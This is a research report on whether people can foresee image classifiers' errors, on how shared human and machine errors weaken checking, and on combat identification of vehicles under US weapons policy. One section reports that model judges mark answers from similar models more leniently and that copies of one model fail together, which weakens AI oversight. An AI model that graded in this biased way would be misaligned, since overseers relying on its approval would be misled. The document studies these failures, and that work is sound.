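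Sharing a machine's errors therefore helps a supervisor predict them only when the supervisor can sense that a picture is hard. In the earlier example, the supervisor and Machine A misidentify the same 20 distant or half-hidden vehicles out of 100, while Machine B misidentifies 20 in plain view. Suppose the supervisor and Machine A also choose the same wrong labels, and the supervisor feels unsure about 12 of their 20 errors but is wrongly confident about the other eight. The table shows what happens if the supervisor expects the machine to choose the same label they would, and to be wrong wherever they feel unsure.

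| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels predicted correctly | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Errors foreseen | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Correct labels doubted | 0 of 80 | 12 of 80 |

The supervisor still misses eight of Machine A's errors. If the supervisor had felt sure about all 20 hard vehicles, they would have predicted every label and foreseen no errors.

Predicting risky conditions is less precise, but a supervisor can do it before any picture arrives. Someone who knows that a machine mislabels a third of vehicles in fog can stop relying on it when fog comes in, even without knowing which vehicles it would mislabel. In the example, the supervisor's belief that distance is risky would be correct for Machine A but not for Machine B.

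*It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) proposed two separate tests of how well people can predict a model that answers questions about pictures. In "knowledge prediction", people guess the model's exact answer, and in "failure prediction", they guess only whether the answer will be correct. Some later experiments combined the two tests, which makes their results harder to apply to a supervisor.

### Expecting the machine to agree

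In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how a version of ResNet-50 would label photographs. They told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. On each of 150 trials, participants saw a photograph and two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and chose the one they thought the robot would give. The network labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. When it was wrong, the two options were the true label and the network's label. Participants never learned whether their predictions were correct.

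The 76 people who received no further help predicted 85% of the network's correct answers but only 33% of its errors. They mostly chose the true label, whether or not the network had. Over all the trials, their predictions were right 50% of the time, the same as tossing a coin.

Belief projection would produce this pattern. Someone who always recognised the object and assumed the network did too would predict all of its correct answers and none of its errors. Participants' answers resembled belief projection more than any other simple strategy that Yang and colleagues considered.

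Seven other people rated whether they could tell each pair of categories apart, as a measure of familiarity. The more familiar the pair, the better participants predicted the network's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors. This is further evidence that people judge the network by their own ability. For example, someone who knows dogs can easily tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier and expects the network to do so too, while someone who finds the breeds hard to distinguish is more willing to believe it might make a mistake.

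The same results could arise if people assumed that the network was usually right, because they would then choose whichever label they believed to be true. The experiment cannot distinguish this from an assumption that the network sees as they do. In either case, a supervisor who is sure of their own label will also be sure that the machine chose the same one.

The 33% may also overstate how many errors people foresaw. A participant who mistook the barn for a flagpole, as the network did, would choose "flagpole" and get credit for predicting an error they had not noticed. Yang and colleagues did not ask participants to label the images themselves, so they could not count such cases.

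Other participants saw saliency maps and four example photographs. The maps highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced the network's label. To make them, the researchers hid random parts of the image 1,000 times and recorded which visible parts kept the score for that label high. A program chose the photographs, two from each category, because they would lead a similar network to the same label. With both aids, people foresaw 44% of the errors but predicted only 79% of the correct answers.

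The maps did most to reveal errors, especially in familiar categories. A map might show that the label for a barn depended more on its weathervane than on the building. Well-chosen examples mainly helped people predict correct answers in unfamiliar categories.

The value of the aids depends on how often the machine errs. In the experiment it was wrong two thirds of the time, and the aids raised the share of correct predictions from 50% to 55%. If a supervisor foresaw errors and doubted correct labels at the same rates with a machine that mislabels 20 of 100 vehicles, the aids would raise the number of errors foreseen from six or seven to about nine, still less than half. They would also raise the number of correct labels doubted from 12 to 17, so the supervisor's predictions would be right 72 times instead of 75. The aids would increase the number of correct predictions only if the machine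 was wrong more than about 36% of the time. An armed force might still accept five more false alarms in return for two more foreseen errors, because a missed error could kill someone.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, repeated the test with photographs that people find easy but networks confidently mislabel, such as an accordion that the network labelled "breastplate". The researchers call these adversarial images "natural" because nobody has altered them. The experiment had 160 participants and also included ordinary photographs, some that the network had labelled correctly and some that it had not. The percentages below are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model and describe a typical participant and category.

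| Help given | Correct answers predicted | Ordinary errors predicted | Natural adversarial errors predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Saliency maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Without help, people failed to predict about three quarters of the errors of either kind. Saliency maps again helped more than examples did, and adding examples to the maps made people's predictions slightly worse. Even with the best help, people did no better than chance at predicting the errors that a supervisor would find most absurd.

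### Guessing the wrong label

Other experiments seem to show that people can predict a machine's mistakes after all. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used pictures that other researchers had generated or altered to make networks mislabel them. Many were abstract patterns, such as a round golden blob that AlexNet had labelled "bagel". Given the network's label and one taken at random from another image, participants picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they had to choose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants matched the network more often than chance.

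In seven of the eight experiments, participants had to predict the label, not whether it was wrong. Zhou and Firestone had told them that the machine sometimes gave surprising answers and that these images had caused those answers. Someone who knows that a label is wrong may be able to work out what it is, but a supervisor gets no such warning and first has to suspect the error.

The 88% figure also makes the agreement look closer than it was. It is a percentage of participants, not of answers, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing would produce one match on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the network. Half of those with exactly one match counted too. By this method, about 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing if they had all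 guessed at random. On average, the real participants matched the network's label on 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance, and none matched it on half or more.

One detail of the reanalysis fits well with belief projection, in which people predict a machine's label by choosing their own. Zhou and Firestone ran the 48-label experiment twice, asking one group to guess the machine's label and another to say what each image was. The groups matched the network on 10.1% and 10.0% of images, respectively, so trying to think like a machine made no visible difference.

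Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much the results depended on the choice of labels and images. For each of ten images, participants chose between AlexNet's label and three others. When the others were random, participants could rule out those that looked nothing like the image, and they chose AlexNet's label 50% of the time, where chance was 25%. The figure fell to 28.5% when the alternatives were things that looked similar. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet had labelled "volcano", these included "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". When the researchers kept random labels but used less recognisable images from the same categories, the figure fell below chance. On new images resembling television static, people did no better than chance.

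People can sometimes tell what kind of thing a network has mistaken an image for, but they rarely pick out the label it gave from similar alternatives. In combat identification, the alternatives are often similar. Knowing that a network will not label a tracked vehicle "bicycle" is of little use to a supervisor who needs to know whether it will label the vehicle an ambulance or a troop carrier.

### Projecting human difficulty

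People also use their own sense of difficulty to predict where a machine will fail. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested this in *Human Learning about AI* with 414 maths problems. ChatGPT 3.5, now long out of date, solved 82% of them, and people solved 67%. The problems people found hard were no harder for the AI. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict whether the AI would solve particular problems, and another 222 to predict whether a randomly chosen person would.

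For every ten-point rise in the percentage of people who failed a problem, participants thought a person's chance of solving it was 6.5 points lower and the AI's chance was 3.2 points lower. The AI's actual chance stayed about the same. Participants who assumed that the AI was always right would not have expected any decline, so people do seem to project their own difficulties onto a machine, though less strongly than onto another person.

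Projection also affected what participants learned from watching the AI. A failure on an easy problem lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised them more than a success on an easy one. This makes sense when judging a person, since someone who can't add probably can't do calculus, but it misleads people about a machine whose strengths follow a different pattern from a person's.

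In a second experiment, participants repeatedly assigned problems to either a person or the AI and saw whether the problem was solved. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 decisions, many participants still preferred to give everything to one or the other. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants chose it for all the problems. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%.

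If this carried over to images, a display that made a machine seem human in manner could encourage a supervisor to assume that it also saw like a human. The experiment involved maths and had only 117 participants, so it gives a reason to test such displays but doesn't show that they cause harm.

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real failures. One group saw failures that a person might have made, while the other saw stranger ones that parents had rated as equally useless. For example, if a parent asked which car seat to buy, an understandable failure might be advice on where to install one, and a strange failure might be advice on baby food. Trust fell 75% more after the strange failures than after the understandable ones. Of the parents who saw strange failures, 39% chose to receive a link to the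 chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. The strange failures were a poor guide to the chatbot's quality, because most of its answers were very useful.

Projecting one's own thinking onto another party is a reasonable way to predict their choices when the two are similar. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other people's choices substantially more accurately than an AI's. The same strategy might help people predict a machine that makes human-like errors, but the choices in that study did not involve recognising images.

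### Surprising errors and learnable errors

Strange errors do not always make people less willing to use a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then stated how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing that a success would earn them $0.50.

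More errors reduced the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, bids were similar after errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and hard ones ($0.25), and the difference was not statistically significant. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI significantly more than errors on hard ones, so they may change people's beliefs about AI without changing what they will pay. An exploratory analysis found that people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while people who followed AI more closely did not.

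To explain this, the researchers distinguish between "alignment", how well a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expected, and "clarity", how certain the user is about what those strengths and weaknesses are. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, which is very unlike a person, but nobody finds it confusing. A user can also reach clarity without alignment, by gaining experience or because the errors follow an obvious rule. Both patterns in the experiment were easy to notice because the failures depended on how complex the diagram was, which might be why the less human-like pattern did so little damage. The researchers suggest testing the idea with errors that follow a less obvious pattern, or no pattern at all.

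If all 20 of Machine B's errors were on vehicles filmed from directly above, a supervisor could learn to check those, even if the weakness seemed odd. If the 20 vehicles had nothing visible in common, the supervisor could learn how often the machine failed but not which vehicles it would get wrong. Errors can therefore be made predictable either by making them more human-like or by giving them a pattern that people can learn.

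### Learning a machine's error pattern

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) found that people could quickly learn to predict a model's behavior. Each participant saw 100 images with the same question, such as "Is it raining?", and predicted either the model's exact answer or whether it would be correct. Some participants received feedback on the first 50 images. The table shows how they did on the other 50.

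| Prediction | Simple rule | No feedback | Feedback on 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the answer be correct? | 58% (always "yes") | 63% | 76% |
| What will the answer be? | 31% (the model's most common answer to that question) | 21% | 51% |

Feedback helped more with predicting answers than with predicting errors, partly because people started out much worse at predicting answers. The model had crude habits that were easy to learn. It usually answered "no" when asked about rain, whatever the picture showed, and it estimated the number of people from the general layout of the scene. Learning these habits also gave participants some idea of which questions the model was likely to get wrong, such as those that required detailed counting.

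Saliency maps and displays of the model's confidence made no significant difference, with or without feedback. Yang and colleagues and Folke and colleagues did find gains from saliency maps, so an armed force could not assume that such maps would help its own supervisors. A small network given the model's scores for all 1,000 possible answers correctly predicted 81% of the model's successes and failures. Such a program might be better than a supervisor's intuition at finding doubtful labels.

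People learned much less in a later experiment at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether an image classifier would label pictures as related to baseball. Participants saw three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's label after each prediction. The researchers chose the pictures so that the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 in each block, so someone who always predicted that it would be right would have scored 14 per block.

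People who saw only the pictures scored 12.0 in the first block, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third. After 40 rounds of feedback, they would still have done better by assuming that the classifier never failed. They expected errors, but often on the wrong pictures. They labelled 98% of the pictures correctly themselves, so nearly all of the classifier's errors, like Machine B's, were on pictures that people found easy. One participant wrote that only their confusion had changed during the experiment. Some of the more successful participants worked out that the classifier seemed to rely more on the playing field and uniforms than on bats and gloves.

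In the second and third blocks, another group also saw the four pictures closest to each test picture in the classifier's internal features. The classifier was more likely to mislabel a soccer picture if its neighbours were baseball pictures. This group scored 14.3 in the last block, just above the score for always predicting a correct label. But their own labelling fell from 99% correct in the first block to about 93% in the other two. For one picture, only 56% of them identified the subject correctly, compared with 99% of those who had not seen the neighbouring pictures. The extra information helped people predict the classifier but made them somewhat worse at identifying the pictures themselves, which a supervisor needs to do to correct an error.

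People also find it hard to learn which kinds of task a machine is good at. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Two thirds of the participants then saw the true scores. The researchers had matched the AI and the other people for accuracy on each topic.

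Participants who saw the scores adjusted their estimates within the first four to six sets and changed them little after that. They noticed some differences between topics but still underestimated those differences at the end. They expected success on one topic to carry over to the others more for an AI than for a person. They also continued to rate the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points out of 12 higher than equally accurate people. Even with regular feedback, a supervisor with the same tendency might see a machine identify aircraft reliably and then trust it too much with trucks.

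How much people can learn about a model probably depends on the pattern of its errors. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who varied the rule that determined when an AI failed. People understood the AI less well as the rule became more complicated and more random. This would explain why participants learned so much about a model that nearly always answered "no" to one question, and so little about a classifier whose errors depended on thousands of internal features. A machine that fails in one kind of weather might therefore be easier to supervise than one with fewer but scattered errors.

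### Do more human-like errors make a machine easier to predict?

The most direct evidence comes from *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022). To learn which cases people found hard, the researchers asked 305 people to make 50 judgments in one of three tasks: whether a face belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted a second date. They then created artificial advisers that were equally accurate but made different errors. Some failed only on the cases people most often got wrong, some only on the cases people most often got right, and some at random.

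Another 596 people answered each question, saw the adviser's answer and then gave a final answer. For the first 25 questions, they also learned who had been right. Afterwards they rated how well they could predict the adviser, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating was about 0.57 for advisers with human-like errors, 0.23 for those with random errors and 0.01 for those that failed where people usually succeed. Participants also thought the advisers with human-like errors were about six percentage points more accurate than those that failed where people usually succeed, although the two were equally accurate.

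These ratings measure how predictable the advisers felt, not how well people could predict them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues thought it plausible that people would predict the human-like advisers better, and suggested that future research test this. But an adviser could feel predictable even to people who can't foresee its errors. Participants' first answers matched the advice 74% of the time when the adviser made human-like errors, 56% when its errors were random and 43% when it failed on easy cases. Someone who always expected the adviser to agree with them would therefore have predicted far more of the human-like adviser's answers than of the others'. If they were also confident in their own answers, though, they would not have expected any of the adviser's answers to be wrong.

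Human-like behaviour doesn't necessarily make the inside of a model easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could predict which part of a new image would activate a particular feature inside a model, and whether they could describe what the feature represented. The features of four large pretrained models, including CLIP and SigLIP, were harder to understand than those of two older vision transformers trained on labelled images. Features were easier to understand in models that matched people's broad categories, but not in models that matched their finer perceptual judgments. CLIP makes relatively human-like errors, yet people found its features relatively hard to interpret. The study did not test whether people could predict a model's errors, which is a different task from predicting what activates a feature.

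No experiment found so far has varied a vision model's error consistency with people and measured how well supervisors then predicted its errors. Such an experiment could compare two models that are equally accurate but differ in their error consistency (κ) with people. For each image, participants would give their own label and say how sure they were, then predict the machine's label and whether it would be wrong. The participants' own labels would let researchers distinguish someone who foresaw an error from someone who made the same mistake.

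## If the machine errs where its supervisor errs, who catches the mistake?

When a machine and its supervisor both get a sighting wrong, nobody is left to correct it. Suppose both label the same 1,000 sightings as hostile or not hostile, and each gets 800 right. The supervisor chooses a label before seeing the machine's. The table shows how the results would divide at two levels of error consistency (κ).

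| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only the person right | 160 | 80 |
| Only the machine right | 160 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |

The rise in κ triples the joint failures, from 40 to 120. The person is right on 160 of the machine's 200 errors in the first case but on only 80 in the second. In return, the person makes fewer wrong objections, because the number of correct machine labels they would dispute also falls from 160 to 80. If both observers have an error rate of e, the share of sightings that both get wrong is:

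e² + κe(1 − e)

At 80% accuracy, each rise of 0.1 in κ therefore adds 16 joint failures per 1,000 sightings.

Because the supervisor and the machine are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements. A supervisor who always imposed their own label would end up with 800 correct labels whether κ was 0 or 0.5, the same as with no machine. Different mistakes help only if a disagreement prompts the supervisor to get more information, for example by zooming in, waiting for a better view or asking another unit. If that settled every disagreement correctly, the pair would get 960 sightings right at κ = 0 and 880 at κ = 0.5, but they would have to settle 320 disagreements at κ = 0 and 160 at κ = 0.5.

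*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that safety depends more on joint failures than on the machine's accuracy, because a hazard gets through only when the person and the machine both miss it. This is true when either of them can raise the alarm. An armed force could meet this condition by holding fire whenever the two disagree. Civilians would then be at risk only when both misidentified them, but the rule would also delay action against real enemies, and would do so more often if the machine's errors differed from its supervisor's.

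Agreement is also weaker evidence when errors overlap. At κ = 0, the supervisor and the machine agree on 680 sightings and are both wrong on 40 of those, or 6%. At κ = 0.5, they agree on 840 and are both wrong on 120, or 14%. With a longer list of labels, some joint failures would show up as disagreements. A supervisor who assumed the machine's errors were independent of their own would trust the agreed labels too much. Radiologists may make a similar mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the statistical dependence between the predictions and their own information.

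Even between two people, κ is above 0. It averaged 0.43 on the standard benchmark of altered images, so one person checking another would be close to the second column of the table. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software, cites Knight and Leveson's finding that human teams working independently make correlated mistakes. A machine whose errors overlapped with a person's as much as a colleague's do would be about as good a check as a colleague.

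### Pairing people with machines

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) compared person–machine pairs with machine–machine pairs. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, including airplanes, ships and trucks. They trained 13 classifiers on crowdworkers' labels and tested them on 10,000 other images. The classifiers were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate, while each of three sets of crowdworkers' labels was about 82% accurate.

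The table shows the results of pairing a basic classifier that was 85.0% accurate with a person or with the best available second classifier. The third column and κ are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Partner | Partner's accuracy | Share of the basic classifier's errors that the partner got right | Images that at least one got right | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 81.9% | 72% | 95.8% | 0.11 |
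| A second classifier | 90.0% | 49% | 92.3% | 0.56 |

The second classifier was more accurate than the person but would have corrected far fewer of the first one's errors. Classifiers resembled each other more than they resembled people even when the researchers trained them on different sets of labels or used different architectures.

The figures for "at least one" are a ceiling, because they assume that someone always knows which of the two to believe. Liu and colleagues also tried a realistic rule, which replaced the classifier's label with its partner's when the classifier's confidence was low. This raised the basic classifier's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the partner was a person and by 2.4 points when it was a second classifier. For the most accurate classifier, the gains were 2.7 and 1.2 points.

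These were old classifiers, and the result may not extend to current models or other kinds of image. The crowdworkers also mislabelled nearly a fifth of the photographs, all of everyday objects and animals, so some of their errors were probably careless slips. Such slips rarely coincide with a machine's errors, so a trained supervisor who erred only on difficult vehicles might share more errors with the machine.

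Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when a person and a machine should do better together than two people or two machines. They had 145 people label noisy images in 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks labelled the same 4,800 images. The researchers' statistical model gives each observer a hidden score for every label and estimates how strongly two observers' scores correlate. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. (These correlations are not κ values, because they also draw on confidence.)

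If two observers are equally good at separating the right label from the wrong ones, and their scores have a correlation of ρ, combining their answers multiplies that ability by:

√(2 / (1 + ρ))

The gain is about 20% for a correlation of 0.4 and about 8% for 0.7. But with the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions, their formula for unequal observers implies that pairing a person with a network works best only if the network's ability is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. Above that range, adding a second, similar network would improve performance more than adding a human supervisor, even though the two networks would make similar mistakes.

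In this study, a computer program combined both observers' answers, using how confident each was and which labels each tended to confuse. On the noisiest images, the combined answer was right 75% of the time with all this information and 64% without any of it. A supervisor would have to weigh the same evidence in their head. Recording how sure the supervisor feels about each label would be a simple way to help, since human confidence ratings improved the results about as much as correcting for typical confusions did.

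Steyvers and colleagues conclude that a machine's advice should be as independent of human judgment as possible. They point out that this conflicts with the aim of building models that imitate how people process information. It also conflicts with the proposal to make a machine's errors more human-like so that its supervisor can foresee them.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

All of these figures assume that the person judges each picture without seeing the machine's label. If a supervisor whose errors are independent of the machine's sees the machine's label first and adopts it on half of the sightings, they miss half of the 160 errors they would have corrected. Joint failures then rise from 40 to 120, the same as at κ = 0.5. Klein and colleagues used this copying model to explain κ, but here the supervisor actually copies the labels. If κ were already 0.5, a supervisor who copied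 half of the labels would correct only 40 of the machine's 200 errors.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the benefit of a machine's help as the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for misusing that information. A machine whose errors differ from its supervisor's adds more information, but a supervisor who copies its labels may lose much of the benefit.

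In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in non-visual tasks. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a planned action was unsafe. Without help, the most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and the language model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. At least one of these two answers was right on 78.0% of the questions.

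Other participants saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale but without the model's confidence. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. It rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those Sonnet got wrong. Joint failures therefore rose from 22% to about 28% of all questions. An armed force that tracked only its supervisors' overall accuracy could miss a similar decline in their ability to catch errors.

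A list of alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the correct answer was also on the list, participants who chose an answer from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time in one set of questions and 16% in another. Shi and colleagues did not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the decline. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reported a milder result on 122 questions about which an AI was unsure. Seeing the AI's two leading answers helped people when it was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong.

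Another option is to show the supervisor the evidence but withhold the machine's label. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences that people and an AI checked for factual accuracy. The AI was right on 87.7% of them. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and keeping the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see search results and quotations that the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Displays that included the AI's labels and confidence led people to rely on it too much.

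The equivalent in combat identification might be a magnified view or a picture from another sensor, with the machine's label hidden until the supervisor has chosen their own. The benefit may not last, because the evidence stopped helping people in the study as they gained practice.

Sending only doubtful cases to a person also leaves the machine's confident errors unchecked. Based on the accuracies Jain and colleagues report, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences no person would have reviewed. In combat identification, such errors could include misidentifying clearly visible vehicles that anyone would have recognised.

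### Agreement builds trust, difference corrects errors

A machine that errs differently from its supervisor can correct more of the supervisor's mistakes, but only if the supervisor acts on its advice. A supervisor who cannot make sense of the machine's errors may also ignore its advice when it is right.

The experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which the artificial advisers were equally accurate, gives this objection some support. When the advice contradicted people's first answer, they adopted it 43% of the time if the adviser made human-like errors and 26% of the time if it failed where people usually succeed. The table separates good advice from bad, using percentages calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

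| Adviser's errors | Wrong answers that people corrected after good advice | Correct answers that people abandoned after bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 47% | 34% |
| Random | 37% | 21% |
| On cases that people usually get right | 36% | 12% |

People rejected more good advice from the less human-like adviser, but they also rejected more of its bad advice, probably because it was wrong about questions they found easy. This adviser contradicted people more often, so it changed more of their answers (15% versus 11%). Their final accuracy was slightly higher with it, though the lost trust reduced this advantage.

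Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose a system that tries to gain trust and correct errors at the same time. It rests on a simple model of reliance. When people feel surer than some threshold, they keep their own label. When they feel less sure, they follow the machine with a probability of:

r = 1 − d

Here, d is how often the machine's answer differs from people's on cases where they feel sure. If the answers differ on a tenth of those cases, the machine's answers would therefore persuade people on 90% of the doubtful ones.

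For example, suppose a supervisor working alone would get 50 of 100 doubtful vehicles right. Suppose also that they accept the machine's answer on doubtful vehicles as often as it agrees with them on the vehicles they feel sure about. An "aligned" machine that agrees with them on 95% of the sure vehicles but is right on only 55% of the doubtful ones would bring their total to about 55. A "complementary" machine that agrees on only 60% of the sure vehicles but is right on 90% of the doubtful ones would bring it to 74. A machine with 95% agreement and 90% accuracy would bring it to 88.

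Amin and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a single model cannot be best at both tasks if the tasks conflict. They therefore train two models. The aligned model learns to reproduce people's labels, mainly from images on which people are confident, and the complementary model learns the correct labels, mainly from images on which people are unsure. For each new image, the system shows the label from the model with higher confidence, so it does not need a measure of the person's confidence.

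They tested the system on photographs of five everyday objects and five dog breeds. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time. For the behaviour-aware model in the table, they trained a single model to maximise the team's accuracy under the same model of reliance.

| Assistant | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the person with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% |
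| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Behaviour-aware | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

In this simulation, people performed worse with the aligned model than they did alone. They trusted it because it agreed with them on easy images, then followed it on hard ones, where it was unreliable. A machine with human-like errors could mislead a supervisor in the same way. The complementary model was slightly less accurate than the aligned one by itself but much more useful to the team.

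These results show what would happen if people relied on machines as the model assumes. Nobody used the system, and the researchers instead simulated people's decisions from a pilot study with 4,644 human labels, so the results cannot show whether agreement on easy cases earns that much trust. The switching system was also far more accurate by itself than the other assistants, which Amin and colleagues had stopped training early so that people could still contribute. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better labels rather than from how it handled trust.

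The switching system would have done about 7.5 percentage points better without the person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should be involved if always following the machine would give better results, unless there are ethical or legal reasons. Those reasons may be strong in combat identification, but a force that keeps a person involved because of them should not assume that the person also makes the labels more accurate.

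Training a machine to agree with people when they feel sure also carries a risk. A supervisor who felt sure that a civilian truck was hostile might reconsider if the machine disagreed, but the switching system would tend to repeat the supervisor's label, which would remove the warning and add false confirmation. The model of reliance doesn't capture this risk because it assumes that a confident person ignores the machine.

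### Machines that check machines

A second model could check far more labels than a person can, but like a person, it helps only when it is right where the first model is wrong. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of a person and a model, and 0.60 between those of the two models they tested, Sonnet and Gemini. When two observers are equally accurate, this correlation equals κ. If the figures carried over to the 1,000 sightings, a person would be right on about 94 of the first model's 200 errors, and a second model on 64. Results for images could differ. Older vision networks often agreed more closely than Sonnet and Gemini on what they got wrong, but the strongest recent models were seldom all wrong on questions that people found easy.

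Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the problem in language models. They extended κ to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability a model gives each option. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that, by this measure, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The models are now old and the questions were multiple-choice, but the result adds to the evidence that a different developer does not guarantee different errors.

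A model that judges another model's answers may also be too lenient when the two make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers as right or wrong without access to the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A supervisor might therefore take a second model's approval of a label as independent support when it mainly reflected a shared error.

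Many copies of one model offer even less protection. If five observers were each 80% accurate and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 94% of the time. Five copies of a model that is 80% accurate would normally give the same picture the same label, so their vote would still be right only 80% of the time. Copies on different drones would see a vehicle from different angles, which might make their errors differ somewhat, but an unfamiliar paint scheme could still mislead all of them.

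Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake at around the same time. Suppose one person supervises 50 drones that all carry the same model. If a new type of ambulance appears and the model labels it a troop carrier, the supervisor could face dozens of wrong labels within an hour, and each would look more credible because the others matched it. With 50 independent models, the errors would be spread over time, and some drones would label the ambulance differently. The one advantage of copies is that a supervisor who discovers the mistake on one drone can warn everyone using that model not to trust the label.

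## How have soldiers fared when a machine helps to tell friend from foe?

Machines have helped soldiers tell friend from foe for decades, with mixed results. In experiments, people lost trust in an aid after seeing it fail, especially on cases they found easy. Explaining why it failed restored their trust, whether or not the aid deserved it. In the best-documented failures in war, crews of the US Patriot air defence system trusted it too much and shot down two friendly aircraft. They could not see the aircraft themselves and had little information except the machine's label.

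### What the rules ask people to foresee

The main US policy on partly or fully autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that choose their own targets and "semi-autonomous" ones, which engage only what an operator has selected. It therefore also covers a weapon system whose software only identifies possible targets and points them out to an operator. The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

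Several of its requirements concern predictability. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a system will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", including against an enemy who adapts. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and relevant personnel must be able to explain the technology and its data sources. Operators and commanders must also learn what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the explanation requirement was new in 2023 and links it to the rise of deep learning, which often produces systems that are hard to explain.

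A machine could meet all these requirements even if none of its errors were human-like, as long as they followed a pattern that trainers could teach operators. The directive does not require operators to predict which individual vehicles the machine will misidentify.

It requires new testing when a system changes, to check that "critical safety features" have not degraded. But a retrained model could pass such a test and still fail on vehicles that its operators expected it to get right.

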